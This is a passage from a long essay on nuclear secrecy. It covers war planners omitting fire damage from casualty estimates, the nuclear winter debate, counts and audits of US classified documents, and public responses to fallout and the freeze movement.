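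The official method estimated deaths from blast pressure using death rates from Hiroshima. Because some of those victims had died in the fire, the method counted fire deaths at the scale of Hiroshima, but it missed how much further fire reaches when the bomb is larger. Postol calculated that including fire would raise expected deaths from large bombs exploding in or near cities by a factor of about two to four. A limited attack on industry might then kill two to three times as many people as the government predicted for an attack aimed at the population. He stressed that the radius of the fire was very uncertain.

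### Why planners counted only blast

Eden attributes the omission to what she calls an organisational frame, meaning an organisation's settled idea of which problems it has to solve and what a solution looks like. The American air force had formed its frame around precision bombing before the Second World War. Its officers thought of a target as a particular structure, such as a factory or bridge, that a bomb had to knock down. They knew what fire could do to a city because American bombers had burned Tokyo in 1945, but after the war they went back to thinking about structures.

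The neglect of fire affected what military planners learned from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent decades studying the effects of nuclear weapons, described the postwar damage surveys in a 2005 letter in *Physics Today*, "Book Review on Fire." The surveyors recorded the fire damage in detail, but it annoyed some of them because it made the blast damage harder to measure. The military then recruited civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shocks, but no comparable experts on fire.

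By the early 1950s, air force intelligence had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage to different kinds of building quite accurately, and nuclear tests improved it further. For a famous test in March 1953, engineers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could film the blast destroying it. John Lewis, who worked on such tests from 1951, recalled in correspondence that his colleagues studied ignition separately from blast to keep the two effects from interacting. Each test therefore taught planners a lot about blast but little about fire, which gave later planners even more reason to rely on blast.

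### Officials who objected

Some insiders noticed the omission early. In 1952, analysts at the RAND Corporation expected a five-megaton bomb on a city to cause a firestorm out to four miles, according to a report published in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004). They briefed officials up to President Truman.

In 1957 Captain John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that criticised planners for ignoring "bonus" effects, meaning damage beyond what they had calculated. The study concluded that smaller bombs would be enough if planners counted all the damage. According to Morse, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

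When the planning staff in Nebraska produced the first SIOP in 1960, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates, the head of the navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, and Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, complained that it counted only blast. Burke wrote that there would certainly be "many firestorms", and that the plan's rules would not have counted some Hiroshima buildings as destroyed even though they were wrecked beyond use. Their concern was mainly military. If planners underestimated what each bomb would do, they would ask for too many bombs.

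The planners answered in a staff study of June 1961. They wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur" after a nuclear explosion, and they cited Nagasaki as a city that had not had one. Eden, following Postol, thinks Nagasaki did have a firestorm, in a valley whose sides acted like the walls of a fireplace. By the time of the study, Gates and Kistiakowsky had left office with Eisenhower, and their memoranda were secret, so nobody outside the government could take up the argument.

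### Fire prediction in the 1980s

Brode reopened the question in the late 1970s. With money from the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, he and his colleagues developed a method for predicting fire damage that could fit into the existing system of vulnerability numbers. In 1983 he and Richard Small reported that predictions of fire damage could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions", despite the weather and other unknowns.

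Other fire researchers disagreed, partly because they were modelling something different. They calculated how fire would spread from one building to the next, which depends on the wind, the gaps between buildings and a good deal of chance. Brode and Postol observed that a nuclear explosion lights fires throughout a large area at about the same time. They argued that the heat from the whole area would then drive the winds, so they didn't need to know which building would ignite which. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) says this difference of scale was one reason she came to believe Brode and Postol.

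Brode's side nearly won in the early 1990s, when planners came close to including fire damage in the war plan, according to CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, a summary of Eden's book by her research centre at Stanford. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency had estimated that fire would reach two to five times as far as blast damage. But the planning staff wanted more work done, and in about 1992 its deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, ended the research. He thought fire was unpredictable and didn't need to be predicted, telling Eden that "fire is gravy" because it just made everything worse.

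Colley's view makes sense if the planner's job is to be sure of destroying a target. A planner who counts only the most dependable kind of damage will rarely overestimate the destruction, and fire does little to a missile silo anyway. But the same caution makes estimates of civilian deaths too low, because leaving out an uncertain cause of death amounts to assuming that it kills nobody. It also leads planners to send more bombs than they need, and each bomb starts fires.

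Pentagon interest revived somewhat in the late 1990s. In 2000 Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fire for a defence agency, according to a list of papers kept by the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. The documents explaining Colley's decision and the later interest were still classified when Burr wrote in 2004.

### Conspiracy or inertia?

In *Whole World on Fire* (Zimmerman, 2005), a review of Eden's book in *Physics Today*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman accused her of mistaking a well-known fact for a hidden one and of imagining a conspiracy to conceal it. He argued that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He described what she saw as concealment as "government at work as usual," with poorly paid people doing an awful job in great secrecy, in an agency that kept doing what it had always done.

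Zimmerman also said that Eden had biased the comparison by assuming a 100-kiloton bomb exploded at ground level, where blast does less damage, but she had used 300 kilotons at 1,500 feet. In letters printed that July (Physics Today, 2005), Zimmerman apologised and explained that he had carried the wrong printout from his table to his computer. But he maintained that a planner who wanted the most blast damage would choose about 5,000 feet. Brode replied that the lower height made sense for a building with several important floors underground. The height makes little difference to Eden's conclusion, because fire covers a larger area than blast damage even at a height that favours blast.

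Eden replied that she had argued "vigorously" against the idea that organisational interests explained the omission, and that she had not written about heroes or scoundrels. Lewis and Brode, both former insiders, backed her. They denied that there had been a conspiracy, but Lewis said his colleagues had lapsed into "group-think". Zimmerman conceded that he perhaps should not have said she saw a conspiracy, though he still thought her quotations made the planners look like villains.

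By the end, the two sides agreed on a good deal. Zimmerman wrote that specialists thought of very large weapons mainly as incendiaries, and that he had learned this rule of thumb in 1980. If so, it is harder to explain why the plans still left fire out after Brode had a method. The lack of calculations, which Zimmerman pointed to, is a good explanation for the 1950s, but Brode thought planners could have done much better even then, and told Eden that they could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958.

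Another critic, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, objected that Eden had taken Brode's side in an unsettled scientific dispute. She had treated the physics as settled because she found the case for it convincing, but she acknowledged that the physicists could be wrong.

### How much secrecy explains

Secrecy can't explain why planners first left fire out. Anyone could read about Hiroshima, and the government's published handbook described how nuclear explosions start fires. The officials who objected in 1960 had access to the plan and still lost the argument. Postol published his estimate in 1986, and Colley cancelled the research six years later. The air force might well have left fire out even if it had developed its bombing doctrine in the open.

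The historian Thomas Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, suggested that officials may have concealed the fires because they feared that citizens who knew about them would oppose the nuclear build-up. Eden had looked for evidence of this and found no sign that planners worried about the public learning the details of their calculations. That counts against a cover-up, but planners who were confident that their calculations would stay secret would not have worried either. Eden acknowledged that research on more senior officers might find more moral concern than she had found "deeper in the bowels of the bureaucracy".

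The case that secrecy helped the omission last is stronger. Eden compares it with engineering failures such as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, where useful knowledge existed but had not reached the designers. Zimmerman thought the comparison failed because engineers corrected those mistakes quickly, while the nuclear planners did not change for five decades. A bridge collapse exposes a bad design, but without a nuclear war, no comparable event exposes a war plan that misjudges the damage. Outside criticism is therefore one of the few remaining checks, and classification kept most critics from seeing the planners' rules.

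Even the people planners briefed learned little. Eden describes a war plan briefing where someone asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and went on with his slides. Presidents relied on the planning staff for such details, so a president was unlikely to discover the omission without an adviser like Kistiakowsky.

The United States can't be compared with a country that planned nuclear war more openly, because none exists. Eden asked historians whether British planners counted fire damage and retired generals whether Soviet planners did, but she got no clear answer. If either did, secrecy alone can't explain why American planners left it out.

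### Nuclear winter comes from outside

Planners who left fires out of their calculations had no reason to estimate the smoke. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky. The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a model of what would follow, which they called nuclear winter.

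In their model, burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, which is above the weather, so rain cannot wash the soot out. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which helps keep it aloft, while the ground below becomes dark and cold. For a 5,000-megaton war, the team predicted that land temperatures would stay below freezing for months. They also predicted severe cooling from only 100 megatons if the bombs hit cities, because the amount of smoke depends more on what burns than on the total explosive power. Harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

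This surprised the Defense Department's scientists, according to *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015). The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, about a tenth of them to study weapons effects. But research on effects made up less than 0.5 per cent of the cost of the nuclear weapons programme, and it concentrated on whether a given weapon would destroy a given target. Department scientists had also failed to foresee that nuclear explosions might damage the ozone layer, a worry that arose in the 1970s from a debate about supersonic airliners. Outsiders made both discoveries because they studied the atmosphere. They did not need secret documents, though they had to make assumptions about the targets.

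The two cases support the claim that insiders knew less than they should have, but their narrow mission explains this at least as well as secrecy does. The idea that smoke blocks sunlight was not classified. Department scientists seem not to have thought of it because nobody had asked them what a war would do to the climate.

Once the idea was public, other scientists quickly raised serious objections. They said TTAPS had neglected clouds, handled rain badly and used only rough figures for how much fuel a city contains. American and international agencies paid for large studies, which moderated the most extreme predictions but still found that a major war would cause catastrophic cooling.

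The Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was a legitimate question but did not change its strategy. In a 1985 report to Congress, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger wrote that the possible effects on climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of American policy, which was to prevent nuclear war. Sagan, by contrast, had concluded that if smoke from burning Soviet cities could ruin American harvests, even a completely successful first strike might destroy the country that launched it. Edward Teller, a leading figure at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He did not deny that the climate might cool, but said there were too many uncertainties to know.

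Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the weapons laboratories stood to gain from the military build-up that nuclear winter called into question. That is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but several of the technical objections were sound. The Defense Department largely lost interest in nuclear winter when the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The dispute over soot

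University scientists returned to the subject in 2007, using better climate models and also studying smaller wars. Some calculated that a hundred Hiroshima-sized explosions in a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet, though less than a nuclear winter would. They also found that Russia and the United States still had enough weapons to cause cooling comparable to the last Ice Age.

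Most scientists agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a city fire in detail and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect on the climate. Critics replied that the team had modelled an American suburb, which has much less to burn than the centre of a crowded Asian city. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel, and that fires with dense fuel could lift soot high enough to cause lasting cooling.

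Ross argues that university scientists have generally expected severe cooling, while weapons scientists have doubted it. The Livermore result does not fit this pattern well. His complaint that the two groups hardly work together is more persuasive. The weapons laboratories have far more money and computing power, and university scientists learn about the laboratories' work from conference talks and published papers. If the groups agreed on assumptions in advance, they could find out whether their models really produce different results.

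Ross quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, who told a scientific committee in 2023 that nuclear winter had implications for national security. He described the United States as more open-minded and "science-driven" than other nations, and seemed to worry that fear of the climatic effects would restrain it more than its rivals.

### The National Academies and the United Nations

Dubey was speaking to a committee that Congress had requested in a defence law for 2021. The committee's report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), covers the effects of nuclear war on climate, ecosystems and society, but not fallout, which was outside its assignment. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the Earth.

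The committee found that scientists know least about the fires and about how people would respond afterwards. They have poor data on what would burn in modern cities. They don't understand well whether rubble burns like standing buildings, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would remove. These gaps give some support to the planners who called fire unpredictable, but decades of research might have narrowed the gaps. The committee called for experiments and for different groups to run their models on the same scenarios.

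In the first phase of the study, the committee examined computer models of the smoke and dust that nuclear explosions and fires would produce. The National Academies explain that this work required classified information, so only members with clearances took part. The second phase was unclassified. Readers without clearances can follow the published reasoning but cannot check what the cleared members learned.

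The public scenarios also do not come from real war plans. The committee proposed four, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, based on available estimates of national stockpiles and general assumptions about targeting. It could not say how many of the warheads would fall on cities, although the amount of smoke depends on this. It recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories and had paid for the study, bring experts together to write more realistic scenarios. This leaves the weapons establishment with a large say in which wars scientists model next, though the agency's funding doesn't make the findings wrong.

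The United Nations is conducting its own study, its first on the subject since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, over the opposition of Britain, France and Russia. The panel is due to report in 2027 on the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from local to planetary scale. It cannot make governments hand over their target lists or damage estimates. Unless the nuclear powers volunteer this information, the panel's members will have to make assumptions about the targets, as the TTAPS team did in 1983.

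## Counting classified documents and testing how many needed to be secret

Nuclear target lists are a tiny part of what governments keep secret. American agencies alone have reported tens of millions of classification decisions a year, and critics say most of them protect nothing. If that is true, the defenders' case for secrecy applies to only a small part of what officials withhold.

### What the numbers count

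For decades the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) collected yearly figures from every agency that classifies information. It counted original and derivative classification decisions separately. If one official classifies the range of a missile and 500 analysts then mention it in reports, that counts as one original decision and 500 derivative ones.

The figures below for 1988 come from ISOO's *FY 1988 Report to the President*, those for 1996 to 2012 from its *Annual Report to the President* for 2012, those for 2016 from Price (2017) in *National Archives*, and those for 2017 from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

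| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2,509,000 | 7.9 million |
| 1996 | 105,000 | 5.7 million |
| 2004 | 351,000 | 15.3 million |
| 2008 | 204,000 | 23.2 million |
| 2009 | 183,000 | 54.7 million |
| 2012 | 73,000 | 95.2 million |
| 2016 | 39,000 | 55.2 million |
| 2017 | 59,000 | 49 million |

Derivative decisions peaked in 2012. The jump in 2009 came when ISOO told agencies to start counting emails, web pages and instant messages, so it is weak evidence that the number of secrets grew. Older figures are no more reliable. ISOO's *Report to the President* for 2001 put that year's derivative decisions at 32.8 million, but the chart in the 2012 report shows 8.4 million.

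In 2016 the State Department's inspector general found that the department's count had left out documents created in the Secretary of State's office. When the Federation of American Scientists asked ISOO's acting director about the omission, he was not surprised, and said people had long recognised that "an actual count is not feasible" (FAS, 2016). Agencies estimated their totals from samples, usually without a statistician. A joint summary by the government's inspectors general, CIGIE (2019), reports that 7 of 13 inspectors general still found faults in how their agencies produced the numbers.

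ISOO stopped collecting the counts in September 2018, when its director, Mark Bradley, suspended the form agencies used to report them. In *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (2018), he called this the first step towards a more accurate method. No replacement has appeared, and ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) does not give the number of decisions.

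It reports that 1,661 officials could make original classification decisions, down from about 7,000 in 1980. Some of them had not made one for more than a decade. Many more people can read classified information. The Director of National Intelligence reported that about 5.1 million people held or qualified for a clearance in 2013, and about 4.2 million in 2015.

The cost is uncertain too. Agencies put it at $18.39 billion for 2017, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). But their reported spending on clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. ISOO cannot tell whether agencies changed their spending or their accounting.

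### Is the secret library bigger than the open one?

In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of science Peter Galison used such figures to argue that the classified literature is very probably much larger than the open one. He measured open writing by the Library of Congress, whose 120 million items contain about 7.5 billion pages. He assumed that a classified document averages ten pages and, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2017), extrapolated to about 8 billion pages classified since 1978.

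The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks' trove is a mere drop in ocean of US classified documents* made a similar estimate for 2009. Some 55 million classification decisions at ten pages each come to roughly 560 million pages for the year, while the Library of Congress adds about 60 million pages a year.

The total depends heavily on which annual count is used. At the rate ISOO first reported for 2001, about 33 million decisions of both kinds, 24 years would produce 8 billion pages. At the 1988 rate of 10 million, 24 years would produce only 2.5 billion, a third of the library. The ten-page average is also doubtful once the count includes emails.

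Another problem with the comparison is that a library normally counts a book once, however many people quote it, while a classified paragraph adds to the total whenever someone reuses it. In 2024 ISOO's inspectors visited an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found that they were mostly email replies and forwards. The Library of Congress also leaves out much open writing, including most of the web. Galison was probably right that the secret holdings are comparable in scale to a great library's, but these figures can't show which is larger.

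### Rereading samples

To find out how much secrecy is needless, someone with a clearance has to reread the documents. ISOO's inspectors examined 10,933 of them for ISOO's *FY 1992 Report to the President* and recorded 2,878 discrepancies, which they called an error rate of 26 per cent. In 2024 they found errors in 34 per cent of 161 documents. These rates don't show how much of the secrecy was needless, because a document's markings can be right or wrong whether or not it needs to be secret. The most common fault in 2024, for example, was a missing list of sources.

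A more direct test came in 2006, after a historian noticed that agencies were removing declassified papers from the open shelves of the National Archives. ISOO sampled about 1,350 of the 25,000 withdrawn records. It judged that 24 per cent clearly failed the standard for classification and another 12 per cent were questionable. Reason's *Open Secrets* (2006) gives examples, including a translated newspaper story from Belgrade and a CIA assessment of October 1950, made two weeks before China sent 300,000 troops into Korea, that Chinese intervention there was "not probable" that year. The audit also found that the CIA had sometimes reclassified harmless papers to draw attention away from sensitive ones.

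Nearly two thirds of the sampled records met the standard for secrecy, which supports the defenders of classification. But agencies had chosen these records because they thought them sensitive, so the result can't be generalized to all classified documents.

In 2010 Congress ordered inspectors general to audit their agencies' classification in 2013 and again in 2016. The audits mostly reported modest problems. The State Department's inspector general reviewed 34 documents from 2011 and concluded that the department had generally adopted the rules, though two of its offices had not followed some of them effectively. The Justice Department's auditors found no "indications of widespread misclassification", according to beSpacific's *Follow-up Audit*, but did find a persistent misunderstanding of the rules. Auditors at another department selected 49 documents but lacked the clearances to check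 the sources behind 33 of them.

These audits were small, and they mainly tested whether officials had followed the rules. If a classification guide lists a harmless fact as secret, an analyst who marks it secret has followed the rules, and the document passes. ISOO reviewed nine guides in 2024 and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much to the reader's judgement.

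When people outside an agency review its decisions, they release much more. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals from members of the public after an agency refuses their requests. In 2017 it released in full 58 per cent of the documents it decided on, released another 35 per cent in part, and fully upheld the agency on the remaining 7 per cent. In 2024 it fully upheld the agency on 7 of 33 documents. These documents are a poor guide to other classified documents, because requesters choose them and most are decades old. A paper about Laos in 1961 may have needed to be classified then but no longer need to be.

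### What officials guess

Officials' own estimates have almost always been higher than the auditors'. In 1970 a Pentagon panel of scientists thought the government could cut classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 per cent. A year later William Florence, a retired air force security official, told Congress that at least 99.5 per cent of classified information could do no harm if released. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, estimated in 2004 that about half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified.

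These people were estimating different things. Florence was talking about everything in the files, much of it old, while Kean was describing what one inquiry had read. A speaker may count a document as overclassified if one paragraph is secret and the rest is harmless, if it is marked Top Secret but should be marked Secret, or only if all of it should be public. None of them had drawn a sample, so their percentages are impressions. Their agreement that the share is large still deserves some weight, because several had spent their careers inside the system.

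### The Energy Department's review

In the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, who also released the list of nuclear tests, ordered a more systematic study, the year-long Fundamental Classification Policy Review. Experts went through the subjects that the department's rules made secret, rather than a sample of documents, and asked whether each still needed protection. They recommended releasing a good deal of the information and protecting the most sensitive weapon designs more strictly.

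O'Leary's releases also included most of the classified research on laser fusion. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls her initiative the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since 1945, but says it had limited lasting effect because her successors behaved more like her predecessors.

From 1998 Congress made officials recheck declassified files for nuclear secrets released by mistake. By 2006, according to the National Security Archive, they had surveyed some 200 million pages and withdrawn about 6,600, or one page in 30,000. By then officials were also blacking out counts of American missiles that the Pentagon had published during the Cold War.

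### Can a computer tell what is secret?

If classification follows some logic, software should be able to learn it. Souza, Coelho and colleagues, including the historian Matthew Connelly, tested this in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. They gave the software each cable's text, sender, recipient, subject, keywords and responsible office. They trained a combination of seven algorithms on part of the collection and used it to predict the classification markings on the rest.

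The software found 90 per cent of the classified cables, with fewer than 11 per cent false positives. The words of the message helped most. Using only the sender and recipient, the software found 95 per cent, but a third of the cables it flagged were not classified. Cables about military matters and international negotiations were the most likely to be secret, roughly as defenders of secrecy would hope.

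Some of the software's apparent mistakes were human errors. The team found hundreds of cables that the database wrongly listed as unclassified, including one on Japanese sensitivity about American inspection of nuclear facilities. Officials had also sent some sensitive messages with no classification, such as a confidential informant's account of the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

High accuracy shows that officials were fairly consistent, not that the documents needed to be secret. If officials had routinely marked harmless documents Secret, the software would have learned to do the same and still scored well. Souza and colleagues were aware of the limits of their data and called for double-blind tests in which several officials classify the same documents independently. They noted that the government had never published such a test in 75 years. The collection also left out Top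 Secret documents, where a historian would look first for war plans.

### Why officials classify too much

An official who leaves a sensitive fact unclassified may lose a clearance and a career, but classifying a harmless fact carries almost no risk, even though the rules allow a reprimand. Copying an old marking is also quicker than checking whether it still makes sense.

Secrecy also brings status. Richard Nixon complained that officials had used "top secret" so much that it had lost its value, and he wanted a more exclusive category. Officials classify some information out of habit. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the CIA had classified what it spent on wheelchair ramps.

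Embarrassment is harder to prove as a motive. Souza and colleagues found that cables marked Secret were more than three times as likely as unclassified and restricted ones to be missing their electronic text. Several gaps coincided with Henry Kissinger's most controversial decisions as secretary of state. Technical failures caused some of the losses and someone deliberately deleted other messages, but the researchers said they could not tell from their data why those messages were deleted.

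The Moynihan Commission on government secrecy concluded in 1997 that overclassification makes officials take secrecy less seriously and so endangers the secrets that matter. People who want to protect bomb designs therefore have as much reason to want fewer secrets as people who want open debate. The commission asked Congress to set the rules for classification by law and allow it only where there was a demonstrable need.

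### Where reform stands

Congress has not passed such a law. Presidents have instead told agencies to review their classification guides every few years. ISOO attributed part of a 42 per cent fall in original classification decisions in 2012 to the first review. Agencies cancelled 221 of 2,865 guides in the review reported in 2018, according to FAS (2018). In the next round, the State Department (2022) reported that it had neither added nor dropped any major category of secrets. The White House began a wider overhaul in June 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of fiscal 2024.

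By June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 old cables for release, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes similar tools at the CIA. A tool trained on past decisions will tend to withhold the same kinds of information that earlier reviewers withheld, unless someone first changes the standard for release.

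In August 2026 ISOO issued new procedures for the appeals panel, which it described in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to go further by fining the senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and making every agency spend a tenth of its secrecy budget on declassification.

Presidents can also release classified documents at their own discretion. In July 2026 Donald Trump said that one official, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A former official warned that careless releases could get people killed. Such discretion makes some secrets public but doesn't provide a better rule for choosing them.

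### A million trivial secrets and one estimate

All these counts give every classification decision the same weight. Classifying information about the CIA's wheelchair ramps could count as one decision, and so could classifying the Joint Chiefs' estimate of 212 million Soviet and Chinese dead. The estimate matters far more to a public trying to judge the risk of nuclear war.

The counts also include few nuclear secrets, because information that is "born secret" is classified without an official's decision. The State Department made more than half of all original decisions in 2012, while the Energy Department, which guards the designs of American nuclear weapons, does not appear in ISOO's list for that year. An agency could therefore cut its total by 90 per cent without releasing anything that bears on human survival.

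The large number of classified documents harms debate indirectly, because important papers wait behind trivial ones. In 2024 the appeals panel had about 1,200 cases pending and ruled on 14. One of the 14 was a 2014 appeal concerning the papers on Laos in 1961. A historian who asks for a casualty estimate from the 1970s may have to join the same queue.

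## What the public knew, and what people did when told

It was public knowledge that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation. In March 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, including New York. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that nuclear war might end the human race. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026) credits them with a considerable effect on public opinion.

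Some estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill were also public. In 1956 a Senate committee released testimony in which General James Gavin, the army's head of research, said an all-out American attack on the Soviet Union would kill several hundred million people. He said the direction of the wind would determine which countries they were in. In 1959 a congressional subcommittee held open hearings on an imaginary attack on the United States with 1,446 megatons. Its experts expected nearly 50 million Americans to die, about the same as the secret estimate Eisenhower had heard a few months earlier.

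This is a serious problem for the critics of secrecy, as are the mass movements against nuclear weapons in the late 1950s and early 1980s, whose members had never seen a war plan. Looking at a nuclear danger that outsiders could check for themselves is one way to find out whether secrecy still mattered.

### A hazard outsiders could measure

On 1 March 1954 the Castle Bravo test, whose yield Los Alamos had badly underestimated, spread radioactive debris over inhabited atolls, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrongly said that the boat must have been inside the danger zone and that the men's skin injuries probably came from chemicals in the coral rather than radiation. One of the 23 fishermen died that September. The Commission did not disclose until February 1955 that the fallout had endangered life over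 about 7,000 square miles.

Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the boat within weeks. From their measurements, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, worked out that much of the bomb's power came from splitting ordinary uranium, a secret feature of its design. Defenders of secrecy could fairly object that outside measurements had helped reveal the secret, though Soviet scientists could collect the same kind of dust.

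The argument soon moved from fallout in the Pacific to fallout in milk. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones and teeth. The Commission had been measuring it in human bones since 1953, at first in secret. In public, one commissioner, the chemist Willard Libby, said the risk was tiny compared with others that people accepted every day.

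The chemist Linus Pauling answered that a tiny risk to everyone could still kill many people. If fallout gave each person one chance in 100,000 of a fatal cancer, for example, few people would worry about their own odds, but in a world of three billion, 30,000 would die. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

Later that year a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth. A baby tooth takes up most of its strontium before birth and in the first months of life, so one that falls out at age seven records fallout from seven years earlier. Parents sent in the teeth with a form giving the child's date and place of birth. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s. The group eventually collected about 300,000 teeth.

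Public understanding changed quickly. In 1955 Gallup found that only 17 per cent of Americans could say what fallout was, but by 1957, 52 per cent thought it a real danger. The tooth survey hadn't started by then, so it can't have caused this change, but the Japanese findings and the open quarrel among scientists probably helped. The test fallout that worried people was the smaller danger, since even on Pauling's figures it would kill far fewer people than the war that the tests were meant to prepare for.

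### Why the treaty came in 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States exploded more weapons after it than before.

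This was almost exactly what a public worried about fallout in milk would have wanted. President Kennedy appealed to that worry when he argued for the treaty on television, speaking about cancer in children's bones. Graham (1989) studied more than 500 opinion surveys in *The Politics of Failure* and concluded that the public had influenced American decisions on arms control at every stage. By his account, public opinion rarely matters when less than half the public supports a policy, usually prevails at 60 per cent support, and overwhelms opposition at 80. By September 1963 about 80 per cent of Americans favoured the test ban, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

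But that poll came after Kennedy had campaigned for the treaty, so some of the support resulted from the decision to sign it. Fear of fallout had also been widespread for six years without producing a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had since frightened both leaders, and Kennedy hoped that a ban would make it harder for China and others to get the bomb. The generals could accept the treaty more easily because they could keep testing underground.

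Verification also mattered. The two sides had failed to agree on a complete ban because they could not settle how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. Atmospheric tests needed no inspectors, since other governments could detect the debris from abroad. The debris therefore let citizens check their own government and let governments check each other, which makes it very hard to say how much each contributed. Fallout is good evidence that outside measurement can break an official monopoly on the facts, but weaker evidence that an informed public can force a change of policy.

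### War plans left nothing to measure

Outsiders could measure radiation with a Geiger counter, but they had no similar way to check a war plan. Apart from the Schlesinger episode of 1974, they had to guess the targets and base their calculations on those guesses. They were still doing so in 2002, when *Projected US Casualties and Destruction of US Medical Services*, by Helfand, Forrow and colleagues, stated that Americans were debating nuclear policy although no estimate of casualties had been published since the end of the Cold War.

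Their group made two estimates of the casualties from a Russian attack. Since Russian plans were secret, the group first assumed that Russia would choose the same kinds of target as the broadest American attack option, and assigned 2,000 warheads to 1,249 places. It expected 52 million deaths and 9 million injuries, including those from fire, which American planners had left out. The second estimate assumed 500 warheads aimed at the most heavily populated areas, and gave more than 100 million casualties. The smaller attack caused more harm because of its targets, which the group had to assume.

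Even so, the movement of the early 1980s managed without this information. Its main demand, that both superpowers freeze the testing, making and deployment of nuclear weapons, was simple enough for anyone to judge. As many as a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, put support for a mutual freeze at 77 per cent, with few differences by age, sex, income or education. Figures from the survey researcher Tom W. Smith show that support for nuclear agreements with the Soviet government rose from 58 per cent in 1975 to 71 per cent in 1984, although Americans had not become friendlier to that government.

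Under Graham's scheme, 77 per cent support should have been enough to make the political system act. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but within weeks Congress voted to fund a new missile. President Reagan never accepted a freeze. The movement may have pushed him towards the arms talks that produced a treaty in 1987, but Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power also pushed him that way. Graham's cases end in 1980, and the freeze campaign suggests his thresholds were too optimistic.

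### Expecting to die and thinking about something else

The historian Paul Boyer's article *From Activism to Apathy* describes the long quiet period between the two movements. The tests had gone underground, the strontium in milk was falling, and Vietnam soon occupied many of the people who might have protested. Governments classified nothing new in 1963 that would explain the quiet.

Fiske's review shows that the public's inaction had little to do with optimism. In the early 1950s, 68 per cent of Americans thought the military could protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. But the share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 per cent in the 1950s to about 70 per cent in the early 1980s. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. Yet most said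 they seldom worried about it, and very few wrote a letter, gave money or joined a group.

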